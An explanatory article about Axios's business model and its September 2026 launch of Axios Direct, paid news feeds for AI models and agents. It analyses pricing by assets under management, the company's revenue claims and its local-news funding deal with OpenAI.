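# Axios Direct and the sale of news feeds for AI models and agents

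## What is Axios, and how does it make money?

Axios is an American news company that publishes short articles and email newsletters on politics, business, technology and the media. Its readers are mostly professionals, and its income has come chiefly from companies that want to reach them. In September 2026 it announced Axios Direct, a line of paid content feeds for AI models and agents, and said it had already reached its revenue goal for the year. (The JavaScript library of the same name is unrelated.)

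Jim VandeHei, Mike Allen and Roy Schwartz founded Axios in 2016 after leaving Politico, a Washington news outlet, and it began publishing in January 2017. At Politico, Allen had written Playbook, a daily email for people who work in and around government. Companies were eager to appear in it, Brian Morrissey recalled on his podcast, The Rebooting Show, in a September 2025 interview with Axios's chief revenue officer, Jacquelyn Cameron (*How Axios segments its audience*). Axios started with the same model, a free email with influential readers and sponsors who pay to be seen there, and applied it to more subjects than politics.

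Axios writes in a house style that it has trademarked as Smart Brevity. An item opens with the news in a sentence or two, then gives the reason it is important, then sets out the rest in short points under stock labels. Most articles run to fewer than 300 words. The newsletters even carry a word count: Allen (2026), in *Axios AM*, the company's main morning email, put the issue of 13 October at 1,492 words, or five and a half minutes of reading. An invented item about an invented merger would look something like this:

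> **Northmoor Foods** will buy its rival Pike Lane Kitchens for $340 million, the companies said Tuesday.
>
> **Why it matters:** Together they would make about a third of the frozen meals in Midwestern supermarkets.
>
> **By the numbers:** Northmoor will pay $210 million in cash and the rest in shares.
>
> **What's next:** Regulators have until March to object.

A conventional newspaper report could contain the same facts, but the reader would have to find the price and deadline among the quotations and background.

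On 8 August 2022 Cox Enterprises, an Atlanta company that also owned the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*, agreed to buy Axios for $525 million. *An early Axios investor talks about the future of VC-backed journalism* (Brewster, 2022), citing the *New York Times*, put the price at more than five times Axios's projected 2022 revenue, which implies revenue below $105 million. The sale closed in September. Cox took 70 percent, the founders and employees kept 30 percent, and VandeHei stayed on as chief executive. Axios HQ, which sells software for writing staff announcements in the Smart Brevity style, became a separate company with the founders as majority owners, so its sales don't count toward Axios's revenue.

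### Where the money comes from

Nearly everything Axios publishes is free. Axios asks readers to open an account with an email address in return for its articles and newsletters, including local ones. Only Pro content and a few extras for members cost money.

Advertising pays for the free part of Axios. In 2022 Cameron told AdExchanger, a trade publication, that a brand sponsors a newsletter for a week and can change its message during the week. Axios also sells banners on its website, and an in-house studio helps sponsors fit their copy to the Smart Brevity style.

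Much of this advertising is what the trade calls public affairs, in which a company facing a new law or regulation pays to put its case to lawmakers, regulators and the people who advise them. Brewster named Meta as one company that had spent heavily to reach Axios's readers in Washington. Cameron told Morrissey that technology and financial services had always been the two largest categories of client. She also counted the lack of an opinion section as a commercial advantage, because readers in both parties accept Axios and sponsors therefore take little political risk. Press Gazette, a British trade publication on journalism, reported in June 2026 that a newer service helps advertisers show up in the answers that AI systems give.

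Axios also makes money from events, which bring the same sponsors and readers together in person. Cameron said that the one-day Axios AI+ summit in Washington in September 2025 drew a seven-figure sum in advertising. She said 458 people registered, half of them directors or above, so sponsors paid more than $2,000 per person. Part of that money buys time on stage. At a June 2026 event on AI and shopping, Axios (2026) gave two executives of the sponsor, Cheq, a slot titled "View from the Top" and labelled its account of their remarks as sponsor content. Companies also sponsor smaller roundtables. According to Axios (2026), the communications agency Allison Worldwide sponsored one at a New York summit the same month, and two Axios journalists moderated it. Axios has also begun selling tickets to some events.

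Axios Pro Deals, a paid subscription, is the main exception to Axios's free coverage. It covers mergers and acquisitions, venture capital (investment in young companies) and private equity (funds that buy companies to sell them later at a profit), and its subscribers work in or near those fields. Axios lists KKR, Warburg Pincus, Lightspeed and Evercore as subscribers on its sales page, along with a few companies outside finance, such as Johnson & Johnson. Subscribers get daily newsletters, scoops as they break, invitations to events and a tracker of more than 60,000 deals that they can filter and download, which already makes Pro Deals partly a data product.

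Axios publishes no current price for Pro Deals. The sales page invites customers to request a demonstration, a trial and a quotation, and Cameron said in 2025 only that the subscription costs several thousand dollars. Older prices for Axios Pro, the wider line that includes Pro Deals, give some idea of the range. Axios Pro opened in January 2022 with newsletters on deals in financial technology, health technology and retail. One newsletter cost $599 a year, according to *Axios launches $599-a-year Pro newsletters* (Turvill and Kersley, 2022). About a year later, access to every Pro product cost $2,499, according to Digiday's *Axios Pro generated $2 million in 2022*.

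That $2 million came from more than 3,000 subscribers, or less than $670 each, so most of them had probably bought a single newsletter or joined partway through the year. It was only about 2 percent of the revenue Axios had projected for 2022. That year Fabricio Drumond, then the chief business officer, told AdExchanger that Axios wanted half its revenue to come from subscriptions in the long run. Axios has since given up part of that effort. Status, a newsletter about the media, reported that Axios had moved the work of its Pro Policy reporters into free newsletters. Pro Deals survived, and Cameron expects the first customers for Axios Direct to come largely from its subscribers, according to Peterson (2026), in *Axios preps new Axios Direct feeds for AI models, agents*.

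Axios also sells cheaper memberships, each centred on one reporter. *Media Trends Executive*, led by the media correspondent Sara Fischer, costs $395 a year. Members get a monthly newsletter, quarterly reports and a discounted event ticket on top of what readers get free. A similar membership centres on Eleanor Hawkins, who covers corporate communications.

Axios Local, which began in 2021, publishes free newsletters for individual cities and counties. It has grown more slowly than planned. In autumn 2022 it covered 24 metropolitan areas, and Axios told AdExchanger that it would reach 50 by the end of 2023, but the number was 34 when Cameron spoke to Morrissey in September 2025. In *Axios ahead*, a plan for the company published in October, VandeHei (2026) counts more than 100 local journalists and mentions dinners for readers in 40 local markets. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is paying to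 start 13 of the newsletters.

Local also makes most of its money from advertising. Cameron's staff sell to regional banks and to national companies such as Walmart and Meta, which might want to tell readers in Atlanta what they do for the city's economy, rather than to pizza parlours or car dealers. Readers can also become paying members for $25 to $500 a year. Press Gazette reported that the number of members rose from 7,000 at the end of 2025 to 15,000 about four months later. At the lowest rate, 15,000 members would bring in $375,000 a year, much less than one summit can earn.

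### The five reader groups

Cameron organises sales around five groups of readers and says she would rather send clients elsewhere if they want to reach anyone else. Most of the groups have their own newsletter in Axios' catalogue, *Sign up for free newsletters*.

| Reader group | Who is in it | Axios products that fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influencers | People with a say in politics and policy, in both parties | Axios AM, Hill Leaders |
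| Senior executives | Chief executives, other top officers and the level just below | Media Trends Executive; new products by job title, which VandeHei announced in October 2026 |
| Dealmakers and investors | Bankers, fund managers and others who buy, sell or finance companies | Pro Rata (free), Axios Pro Deals (paid) |
| Media and communicators | Heads of communications, their staff and people in the media | Communicators |
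| Local professionals | Educated working readers in the cities that Local covers | Axios Local |

Dealmakers are an example of how Axios makes money from a specific audience. Axios combined the subscribers to Pro Rata, Dan Primack's free newsletter about deals, with attendees of an event on the same subject, and offered advertisers the combined list as an audience. The same people then became the first market for Pro Deals. Axios Direct would be a third thing to sell to some of their employers.

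Morrissey pointed out that technology executives are missing from the list. Cameron answered that many of them read Axios AM and the AI newsletter anyway.

### How software gets hold of news

A large language model, or LLM, is an AI system trained on text to answer questions and write. Someone who asks ChatGPT to summarize a landlord's long letter in plain English is using one.

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for a user, such as searching, reading and acting. *Axios and Every test publishing for AI agents* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) retells an example from *WIRED*. Every morning, an agent sends Michelle Seo, a public relations consultant in San Diego, a briefing that combines her diary with topics from the newsletters she follows. She still gets links to the originals, but the agent reads the newsletters first. More than 75 percent of news executives expect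 such apps to have a large or very large effect on publishers, according to a Reuters Institute report that Columbia Journalism Review cited.

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and copies their contents, usually following links from one page to the next. This copying is called scraping. A search engine can show a bakery's opening hours because its crawler copied the bakery's website some time earlier. If the bakery has changed its hours since then, the search result may be wrong until the crawler visits the site again.

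A content feed delivers items to subscribers' software as the publisher releases them. Podcasts reach most phones this way. The podcast's host lists each new episode in a file written in RSS, an open format in use since 1999, and the phone's podcast app checks that file and downloads new episodes.

An API is an interface through which one program requests data from another under set rules. For example, the weather app on a phone sends a location to a weather service's API and gets back forecast temperatures and chances of rain in a fixed format. The rules commonly cover who may request data, how often and at what price. A publisher can deliver a content feed through an API, so a single product may be both a feed and an API.

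A content licence is a contract that permits stated uses of a publisher's work, usually for a fee. A café needs a similar licence to play recorded music, even if it owns the recording. AI companies have mostly paid publishers a flat fee, but Davies, in *Media Briefing*, describes two newer arrangements. With pay-per-crawl, the AI company pays when its crawler copies a page, and with pay-per-query, it pays when it uses the publisher's work to answer a user's question.

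The uses a licence permits depend a good deal on whether the AI company wants the text for training or for retrieval. In training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts that text better. Retrieval leaves the model unchanged and fetches a text to answer one request. A chatbot can name the capital of France from training alone, but to say who won last night's match it has to retrieve a report, because the match took place after its training ended.

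A contract can allow training on news stories without allowing retrieval of them, or the reverse. OpenAI's agreement with Axios lets OpenAI train models on Axios's free coverage, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Axios wants to save local news with AI*. Training is far too slow for an investment firm that wants to know about a merger within minutes of the announcement. The firm's software would need to retrieve the story or receive it in a feed.

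## What did Axios announce in September 2026?

On 16 September 2026, Axios's chief revenue officer, Jacquelyn Cameron, said the company was about to sell feeds of its reporting designed for AI models and agents. She was speaking at the Digiday Publishing Summit, a media industry conference in Key Biscayne, Florida. Peterson reported for Digiday that Axios would start selling the product, Axios Direct, that month.

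Axios Direct will eventually consist of three feeds, each for a different kind of customer. Cameron called them "pathways" to new revenue. The first is for investment companies that manage a lot of money and act on what they read. The three feeds may not all have been ready at the September launch.

In his October essay, chief executive Jim VandeHei described a wider market. He wrote that Axios would sell the feeds to "businesses and others", and he mentioned companies building their own language models. Those companies could be the buyers of a later feed, but VandeHei did not say which customers each feed was for.

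### The comparisons with Bloomberg and RSS

Peterson described Axios Direct as a Bloomberg terminal and an RSS feed updated for AI agents. A Bloomberg terminal is a subscription service that gives people who work in finance live prices, company accounts, news and a messaging system in one place. The news arrives fast enough to trade on. If Bloomberg reports that a regulator has blocked a merger, a trader can try to sell shares in the company that was about to be bought before the price falls far.

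The first Axios Direct feed also aims to get market-moving reporting to paying companies quickly. Cameron said that customers wouldn't need a physical terminal, though Bloomberg's service now runs as software on ordinary computers.

A bigger difference is that a terminal provides much more than news. A trader who doubts a story can check the share price, the company's debts and the last ten years of its accounts on the same screen. Axios has promised news and information, so a fund would still need to get prices elsewhere, quite possibly from Bloomberg. Axios Direct therefore looks more like an addition to a terminal than a replacement for one. It is also meant for programs, while a terminal is mainly for a person at a desk. The machine-readable news that Bloomberg and Dow Jones already sell to trading firms is a closer match, though less familiar.

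The RSS half of the comparison is about delivery, since in both cases the subscriber's software receives new items without anyone visiting a website. But most RSS feeds are free and open to anyone, and many publishers include only a headline and a sentence or two because they want people to click through to a page with advertising. Software doesn't look at advertising, so a paid feed has to be worth its price without the click. It would presumably contain the whole story, or at least all its facts.

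RSS can also be slow, because many reader apps check for new items only every half hour or so. That is fine for podcasts but too slow for someone trading on news of a merger. VandeHei calls the Axios feeds "real-time", which suggests a delay of seconds, but he gives no figure.

### Who the first feed is for

Cameron described the first customers as "clients who will take an action off of that information". For a hedge fund, the action might be a trade. Suppose Axios reports that a private equity firm is in talks to buy a listed maker of dental software. The fund's agent could identify both companies, check whether the fund owns shares in either and suggest a trade to a manager. An agent with more authority might place the order itself.

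Peterson wrote that these companies probably subscribe to Axios Pro Deals already, and Cameron called the new feed "an important upsell", meaning an additional product for existing customers. The first sales should be easier because Pro Deals subscribers already pay for Axios's reporting on deals. Axios also promises them a dedicated account manager on its sales page, and that manager could offer them the feed.

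But many of the subscribers Axios names on that page are not traders. Lightspeed, Insight Partners, Silversmith Capital Partners and Warburg Pincus mostly invest in private companies. Those deals can take months, and there is no public share price to react to the news, so getting it a few seconds early is worth little. An agent could still help these firms by, for example, noticing that a competitor of a company they own has just raised $40 million, adding the fact to a file and drafting a note to the partner in charge. For that job the feed needs to be complete and get names right, but an hour's delay would do no harm, so the Bloomberg comparison fits a hedge fund much better than these firms.

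Axios hasn't said whether Axios Direct, an upsell for Pro Deals subscribers, will contain any reporting they don't already receive. If it won't, they would be paying for a format that software can read and for permission to use the reporting that way. Both could be worth having, but a firm whose agent can already read its email may not see why it should pay again.

The first feed is for a narrower group than Axios Pro was. When Pro launched, Axios told Press Gazette that it expected to sell to some individuals, such as independent recruiters and lawyers, as well as to companies. The new feed's price is based on assets under management, which a recruiter working alone doesn't have.

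### Why charge by assets?

Companies will pay an annual fee for the first feed. Cameron said the fee will depend on a company's size and its assets under management, which are the total value of the investments it handles for clients. If a pension fund gives a manager $300 million to invest, the manager's assets under management rise by $300 million, even though the pension fund still owns the money.

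Axios Pro started with flat prices, which were the same for an analyst at a small fund as for one at a large fund. Ahmed (2022) reported in *Axios launches Axios Pro Deal newsletter* that $1,799 a year bought the first three newsletters and two more due that spring. According to a help page, Axios offers a reduced rate to companies that buy Pro for the whole organisation, so a big customer can pay less per reader. With Axios Direct, a big customer would pay more than a small one for the same feed.

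Axios hasn't publicly explained the choice, but the likely reason is that the same story is worth more to a firm with more money to invest. Suppose that once a year, a fund learns of a takeover from the feed early enough to make 5 percent on a holding that is 1 percent of its assets. A fund with $200 million would make $100,000, and one with $20 billion would make $10 million.

| | Small fund | Large fund |
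| --- | --- | --- |
| Assets under management | $200 million | $20 billion |
| Holding (1 percent of assets) | $2 million | $200 million |
| Gain from the early story (5 percent) | $100,000 | $10 million |

It costs Axios about the same to send the feed to the large fund as to the small one. If Axios charges everyone $50,000, both funds buy and it earns $100,000. If it charges everyone $500,000, it earns $500,000 because only the large fund buys. The small fund would be paying five times what the feed brings in. If Axios charges the small fund $50,000 and the large one $500,000, it earns $550,000, and both funds still make much more from the feed than they pay for it. Economists call this price discrimination, which means charging customers different prices for the same thing according to what it is worth to them.

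Charging per reader would work badly here because a licence that counts users might count an agent as one user, even if it summarises a story for 300 analysts.

Charging per request has a different problem, because the bill would depend on how often an agent checked for news rather than on what it found. An agent that checks every ten seconds makes 8,640 requests a day, and nearly all of them find nothing new. The customer could save money by checking less often, but that would defeat the purpose of a fast feed. If Axios instead sends out each item as soon as it publishes, there are no requests to charge for.

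Assets under management are also easy to check. Investment advisers registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission report theirs in a public filing, so a large firm can't easily claim to be a small one. Fund managers are used to pricing based on assets, since most charge their own clients a percentage of assets.

Still, a fund's assets are only a rough guide to what news is worth to it. A manager of index funds may hold trillions of dollars and hardly ever act on a story, because it buys whatever is in the index. A hedge fund with $1 billion that trades every day, partly with borrowed money, may gain far more from the feed. The example above also overstates the large fund's gain, because buying $200 million of a company's shares pushes up the price, which buying $2 million may not do. And the more funds subscribe, the less each can gain from a story, because they are all trying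 to make the same trade first.

Company size, the other factor Cameron mentioned, could mean revenue or number of employees. Using the number of employees would bring back something like a charge per reader. If Axios wants to sell feeds to companies outside finance, it will need a measure that works for companies that don't manage other people's investments, such as Johnson & Johnson, which subscribes to Pro Deals.

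### VandeHei's case for the product

VandeHei set out the strategy behind Axios Direct on 24 October, about five weeks after Cameron's talk. He began by warning that people may not need journalists if an AI system tells them what they want to know when they want to know it. He expects this to happen with passive readers, who will be content with what AI selects for them, and he thinks general news will wither as a result. But he expects serious readers and businesses to want more news that people have reported and checked, because they will need information that AI isn't giving everyone else.

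He bases four bets on this. One is Axios Direct, his bet on moving beyond the open web, where anyone can visit a page and a crawler can copy it. The others are local news produced with the help of AI, more in-person events, and products for particular jobs, such as chief financial officer. He chose job titles partly because people often tell AI systems what they do for a living.

He gives three reasons for it, and some are better reasons than others for a customer to buy. One is the decline of search. In a March memo to staff, which Axios (2026) later published, he wrote that language models were displacing Google search and were not yet sending meaningful traffic to media sites. When a chatbot answers a question about a merger from an Axios story, the user may never visit Axios or see its advertisements. An annual fee would appeal to Axios because it doesn't depend on visits, but the decline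 of search gives a hedge fund no reason to pay it.

Another reason, which matters more to a buyer, is that bots are filling the web with rubbish. An agent that searches the open web has to separate original reporting from machine-written copies, some of which add mistakes. A feed from one newsroom has a known source, and VandeHei promises that people have vetted its contents. But a firm could get some of the same benefit for free by telling its agent to read only five or six news sites it trusts, including Axios's free pages. The paid feed has to improve on that, for instance by being faster or including stories from behind the paywall.

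VandeHei's third reason is demand. "Companies are building their own LLMs and pay to ingest truly great reporting," he wrote, without saying which companies or how much they pay. Few businesses train a large language model from scratch, because it is very expensive. Many more connect an existing model to their own documents and subscriptions. "Ingest" could refer to either practice, and a publisher would want quite different contracts for the two.

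AI developers pay for news. OpenAI has a three-year deal with Axios, and VandeHei said in the March memo that Axios was in talks with others. Those buyers want huge amounts of text for products with millions of users. Banks and investment funds want help with their own decisions, so the OpenAI deal is only weak evidence that they would pay too.

Cameron and VandeHei also stressed different things. She talked about clients who act on the news and need it early, while he talked about clean, vetted information, which takes time to check. A hedge fund might want to hear about a probable merger at once, while a company that wants its staff assistant to give correct answers would rather wait an hour for confirmation. Separate feeds could suit both, if Axios is willing to publish some things sooner for some customers.

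VandeHei adds that this kind of revenue rewards quality. This is plausible, because a fund that loses money on a wrong story may cancel, while an advertiser may never notice the mistake. But the same pressure could also lead reporters to focus on the companies and deals that funds care about most.

### Forecasts for 2028 and 2030

The essay ends with two forecasts. VandeHei warned readers that parts of his thinking were controversial or rested on Axios's assumptions, and invited them to disagree.

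He expects that by 2028 Axios will have the widest journalistic presence in America and be the most trusted human source of verified news. He also expects every part of the company to use AI. These are as much targets as predictions, and Axios is far from meeting them. Columbia Journalism Review reported in August that Axios Local was due to be in 43 cities by the end of 2026 and was not yet profitable.

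He predicts that by 2030, AI and new devices will choose and arrange all the news everyone sees, and the shift from the open web to language models will be complete. A reader might get a unique mix of news about her employer, its competitors and her child's school district. He was less sure in March, when he told staff that no one knew how a world built around language models would work, or even what devices it would run on.

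If he is right about 2030, feeds for software could become the main way Axios reaches people, and the first feed, for investment firms, would be a small beginning. But demand for that feed doesn't depend on the forecast, because a hedge fund will want to hear about mergers early whether or not its employees still read websites at home.

### What has launched, and what is still undisclosed

In the October essay, VandeHei wrote that Axios had already created the business line. This confirms that Axios Direct is available to sell, but not that any customer has a working feed. Axios offers a free trial of Pro Deals, and if it does the same with Axios Direct, the first fee could come some time after the first sales call.

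Axios has not named any customers. The firms on the Pro Deals page are obvious prospects, but subscribing to Pro Deals doesn't show that a firm has bought the new feed.

It hasn't published a price either, or how fast the fee rises with assets. The $50,000 and $500,000 in the example above are invented figures, not estimates.

Axios has also not disclosed the technical specification, including the format, the delivery speed and whether customers get old stories as well as new ones. On an undated help page, *Do you have an API or developer tools*, Axios says it has neither for outside use and invites organisations to email about their needs. The page may be older than Axios Direct, or Axios may prefer to arrange access with each customer privately.

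Finally, Axios hasn't said what customers may do with the feed. A fund's lawyers would probably want answers to at least these questions before signing:

- Can the fund train its own model on the stories, or only retrieve them to answer a question?
- Can its agent quote a story in a report that goes to the fund's clients?
- How long can the fund keep the stories, and does it have to delete them if it cancels?
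- What happens to a model that the fund has already trained on them?

The last question is awkward because removing a story's influence from a trained model is much harder than deleting the story from a database. The answers may never become public. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Axios and OpenAI have kept many terms of their agreement confidential, including how much OpenAI pays.

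## How much did Axios's revenue grow, and how much comes from AI companies?

Cameron said in Key Biscayne that Axios's revenue is up between 10 and 50 percent from 2025 and that the company reached its full-year 2026 goal in September. Peterson reported that Cameron declined to give specific figures.

Outsiders can't check any of this because Cox Enterprises is a private company and Axios does not share financial figures (Tobitt, 2026, *Output down, page views up*, Press Gazette). The closest thing to a public figure is a revenue projection for 2022, which Business Standard put at more than $100 million. If revenue in 2025 was $100 million, an assumption made only for easy arithmetic, growth of 10 percent would add $10 million and growth of 50 percent would add $50 million. Revenue would double in a little over seven years at the lower rate and in less than two at the higher rate.

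Cameron also spoke of "significant double-digit growth yet again", so Axios presumably grew by at least 10 percent in 2025 too.

### Can a company meet a full-year goal in September?

Call Axios's 2025 revenue 100. Growth of 10 to 50 percent would then put 2026 revenue between 110 and 150. If Axios earned the same amount every month, it would have two-thirds of the year's revenue by the end of August, just before the month in which it reached its goal. If that was already enough to meet the full-year goal, Axios would finish the year 50 percent above the goal. The goal itself would have been surprisingly low:

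| Growth on 2025 | Revenue for all of 2026 | Revenue by the end of August (equal to the goal) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent | 110 | 73 |
| 25 percent | 125 | 83 |
| 50 percent | 150 | 100 |

Even with 50 percent growth, Axios would have been aiming for no growth. With 10 percent growth, it would have been planning for revenue to fall by more than a quarter. Moving the date to 16 September, when Cameron spoke, only raises the highest possible goal to 106. A company that had just grown by double digits is unlikely to set such a low goal, so at least one of the assumptions is probably wrong.

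Axios's income may be uneven over the year, but most of it would have to come in the first eight months, whereas advertising tends to be strongest towards the end of the year. In 2024 Cameron was counting on the fourth quarter to make up for earlier misses.

More likely, the total includes advertising that sponsors have booked for later months. If a bank agrees in May to sponsor a November event, the sales team has made its sale in May, but an accountant would normally count the revenue in November. If Axios had a goal of 120, it could have earned 85 by mid-September and signed contracts for the other 35, meeting the goal without unusually fast growth.

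Axios has not published how it counts revenue, but Cameron has talked about bookings before. At the same conference in 2024, she said Axios had booked three times as much revenue for the following year as it had 12 months earlier, according to Digiday's *How Axios increased its pre-booked ad revenue by pitching niche audiences*. Newsletters and events suit early booking because places are limited and events take a long time to plan.

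That earlier report is also a reason for caution, because most of the early bookings came from existing advertisers who usually waited until late in the fourth quarter. A customer who signs in September instead of December raises September's sales figures without necessarily spending more. Advertising revenue rose in the first quarter of 2024 but was slower in the second.

Beating a revenue goal also reveals little if only the company knows the goal. A publisher that aimed for 5% growth and achieved 15% would beat its goal, but still grow much less than one that aimed for 30% and achieved 28%. Neither revenue growth nor beating a goal would show whether Axios made a profit.

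### What was growing?

By 29 May Axios had met its first-half revenue goals and was resuming its local expansion, according to Adweek's *Axios Bets That AI Can Make Local News Pay* (2026). In his 20 March memo to staff, which Axios later published, VandeHei wrote that revenue, traffic, demand for events, engagement and local expansion were "all rising at once", but he gave no figures.

Events are probably one source of the growth. Cameron told Morrissey in 2025 that Axios's live business had "absolutely exploded" over the past few years, and Katz (2026), in *Why Publishers Need Live Events Strategies to Thrive*, counted Axios among the media companies whose event revenue was growing. Local advertising may be another source. Axios (2025) reported that it doubled in 2024 and that the company planned to double its local sales staff immediately. But doubling is easier from a small base, and outsiders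 can't tell how much either business added in 2026 without a breakdown of revenue.

In the first quarter of 2026, Axios published 22 percent less than a year earlier but got 30 percent more page views, according to internal data it shared with Tobitt. Average views per story rose by about two-thirds. It was Axios's best first quarter ever for traffic and its second-best quarter overall, after the third quarter of 2024. Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, put visits to the site in March at 32.9 million, the most in a year.

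Some of this growth came from coverage of the war with Iran. The United States and Israel struck Iran on 28 February, and in March Barak Ravid, who covers global affairs, got more page views than any Axios reporter had ever had in a month. Ben Berkowitz, the head of news, said that traffic was growing even without the Iran stories. January and February had already been the busiest months since the 2024 election, helped by reporting on the White House and on a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon.

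These figures and VandeHei's statement in October that "search is dying" can both be true. In March, he had reported rising traffic and the displacement of Google search in the same memo.

Page views per visitor rose by 22 percent in the internal data, so the number of visitors rose by only about 7 percent. Most of the growth in page views came from people reading more pages each. If 30 of every 100 visitors used to come from search and half of those disappeared, visitors from everywhere else would have to rise from 70 to 92, or by about 31 percent, for the total to rise by 7 percent. Newsletters, the app and a run of big exclusives could conceivably produce such a large increase for a quarter. Axios hasn't published the share of its visitors who come from search, and traffic may have changed between March and October.

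Berkowitz also seemed to hold both views. He told Tobitt that Axios had stopped writing stories around search keywords and that "the traditional fire hoses are gone or going away". He also said that readership leads to revenue because good stories attract attention, attention attracts sponsors, and sponsorship helps to fill events. That link is fairly loose, since a sponsor that buys a newsletter for a week doesn't pay 30 percent more when the website gets 30 percent more page views.

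### The agreement with OpenAI

OpenAI and Axios announced a three-year deal on 15 January 2025. OpenAI agreed to pay for new local newsletters in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, Alabama, cities that Axios chose. According to Axios (2025), this was the first time OpenAI had funded newsrooms as part of a deal with a publisher. Google had done something similar with the newspaper company McClatchy in 2019.

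The deal grew in early 2026. *Axios' OpenAI Arrangement* (Korach, 2026) reports that VandeHei told staff in December that Axios would try seven more cities. Cohen later announced nine in *A Different Path on Local News*, an OpenAI newsletter, with new reporters in Colorado, Arizona, Florida and Ohio, bringing the deal's total to 13 newsletters. Axios Local was in 30 cities before the deal and expects to be in 43 by the end of 2026, so OpenAI's money accounts for the whole increase.

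Allison Murphy, Axios's chief operating officer, told Columbia Journalism Review that the payments cover the cost of starting up in each place, including staff and technology. Axios employees also get free credits for the business version of OpenAI's tools, and Axios can use OpenAI's technology to build its own products.

In return, ChatGPT can answer questions with summaries or quotations from Axios, as long as it names Axios and links to the story, and OpenAI can train its models on Axios's free published coverage. *Axios Partners With OpenAI to "Automate" Local Journalism* (Wilkins, 2026) said OpenAI would get all of Axios's content, but the terms Columbia Journalism Review described are narrower. This matters for Axios Direct because, if the licence covers only free coverage, Axios can still sell the reporting in Pro Deals to investment firms without competing against a chatbot trained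 on it.

OpenAI wants local news partly because its users ask for it. According to Cohen's newsletter, ChatGPT gets about a million prompts a week about local news, including crime, courts, local businesses and school closures. ChatGPT can answer these prompts only if someone has reported on the subject.

### AI tools in the local newsrooms

VandeHei wanted to find out whether Axios could automate everything in a local market except the journalist and the journalism. Boulder and Huntsville were the first cities that Axios tried to cover with one reporter each. Murphy described the tools in OpenAI's *How Axios uses AI to help deliver high-impact local journalism* (2026):

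- The Axiomizer is a customised version of ChatGPT. A reporter pastes in a draft, and it suggests a sharper headline and clearer wording for standard labels such as "Why it matters".
- Another tool prepares the daily roundup of links to other outlets. Axios asked reporters which sources they read and how they choose, and put the answers into its instructions for the AI. The reporter picks from a short list, which takes minutes where the old method took hours.
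- AI also summarises the quarterly reader surveys. Axios has one person in charge of audience research for every city, and turning the answers into something useful used to take weeks. Each city now gets a one-page summary in less than a day.

Murphy also wants AI to summarise public meetings, so that a reporter can skip most of a three-hour council session and call the right person about the part that matters. The "Super System" that VandeHei announced in October would also track government action, community data and upcoming events.

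One of the new reporters, Robert Sanchez, writes two newsletters covering two Colorado counties that together are larger than Rhode Island. He told Columbia Journalism Review that, for a story about AI in policing, he used ChatGPT to draft a public records request, then ran the draft through a filter Axios had built to make rejection less likely. When the documents arrived, ChatGPT helped him work out that some were missing and drafted a letter asking for them. He had the three missing files by the end of the day.

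VandeHei wrote in March that Axios's work with AI "falls exclusively outside of the journalism itself". That description is generous, since many readers would count the headline and the choice of links as journalism, though a person at Axios still makes the final decision on both. The claims about time saved come from an interview that OpenAI published about its own customer. They are believable, but they don't show whether the newsletters got better or whether one reporter can cover a city well.

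### Was it a good deal?

VandeHei treats the agreement as an ordinary sale. He told Columbia Journalism Review that if someone offers to pay for your content, you ask how much and say yes if the price seems fair. He had earlier complained about the "welfare-state mentality" of publishers begging OpenAI and Google for money, but added that he would happily take a cheque, according to Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025). He hopes Congress or the courts will eventually set up a system to pay news organisations, but he thinks Axios is badly placed to fight for one because it is young and gives most of its stories away.

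Matt Pearce of Rebuild Local News, a coalition that represents more than 3,000 newsrooms, sees a collective action problem in this. Each publisher may do better by making a deal than going to court, but the deals don't help publishers without one. The Decoder's *OpenAI partners with Axios in latest media deal* added that publishers could neglect their own platforms and come to depend on technology companies. The headline of Engadget's *Axios partners with OpenAI, forgetting the scorpion stung the frog* makes a similar argument more bluntly.

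Dependence on OpenAI's funding is a worry for Axios Local. In January 2025, VandeHei told Nieman Lab that "nothing we do depends on OpenAI" and that Axios would keep the first four newsrooms going if the money stopped. He expected a newsroom to take about three years to reach or approach profit. By August 2026, he said it would be a great success if each city made a profit within five years. If the original term still applies, the funding ends in early 2028, when the nine newer newsletters will be between one and two years old.

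The Next Web's *OpenAI is funding 13 Axios local newsletters in a three-year deal* treated 2028 as the test of whether the newsletters can pay for themselves. If they can, Axios will have shown that its model works, but if they close, OpenAI will mostly have bought training data. The article also noted that VandeHei wrote in August that he could see ahead with confidence for six weeks at most.

Critics have also asked whether Axios can cover OpenAI fairly while taking its money. Axios doesn't mention the deal in its local job ads or in most of its stories about OpenAI, unless they are about media deals. One employee told Columbia Journalism Review that the secrecy had made reporters uneasy. VandeHei replied that both companies took editorial independence for granted and that readers could judge the coverage for themselves.

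Axios has covered allegations that ChatGPT played a role in teenage suicides, and some of the reporters in cities with OpenAI funding have written about local fights over data centres. So the deal hasn't made Axios avoid embarrassing subjects altogether. But readers can't judge a possible bias if they don't know about the payment, and Axios could very easily add a sentence of disclosure to each story.

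Axios may also have given up the right to sue OpenAI. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and other newspapers have sued over training too. Neither Axios nor OpenAI would tell Columbia Journalism Review whether their agreement rules out legal action. If it does, OpenAI is paying partly to avoid a lawsuit, and the deal is a poor guide to what a business might pay for a news feed.

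### How much AI money is there?

Axios has called the payment from OpenAI "significant" but has not disclosed the amount. For comparison, OpenAI has committed $5 million to the American Journalism Project, which helps nonprofit local newsrooms, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026).

The cost of the newsletters gives a rough estimate of what OpenAI pays. In August, Axios advertised local reporting jobs at $65,000 to $125,000 a year. If the 13 newsletters employ 20 journalists at $95,000 each, salaries come to $1.9 million a year. Doubling that to cover benefits, editors, software and sales staff gives $3.8 million, or about 4 percent of revenue for a company with $100 million in revenue. The number of journalists and the doubling are guesses, and OpenAI may also pay a licence fee.

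On those figures, OpenAI would contribute to Axios's growth but would not be the main reason for it. Four of the newsletters already had funding in 2025, so the nine new ones would add perhaps $2.6 million in 2026. That would be about a quarter of the increase if Axios grew by 10 percent, and about a twentieth if it grew by 50 percent. Axios may not count the money as revenue, since companies can treat some outside funding as a reduction in costs.

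Axios probably gets more revenue from AI companies than the OpenAI deal alone suggests, because some of them, such as Meta, also advertise with it. But advertisers pay to reach human readers, so that revenue wouldn't help estimate the market for feeds.

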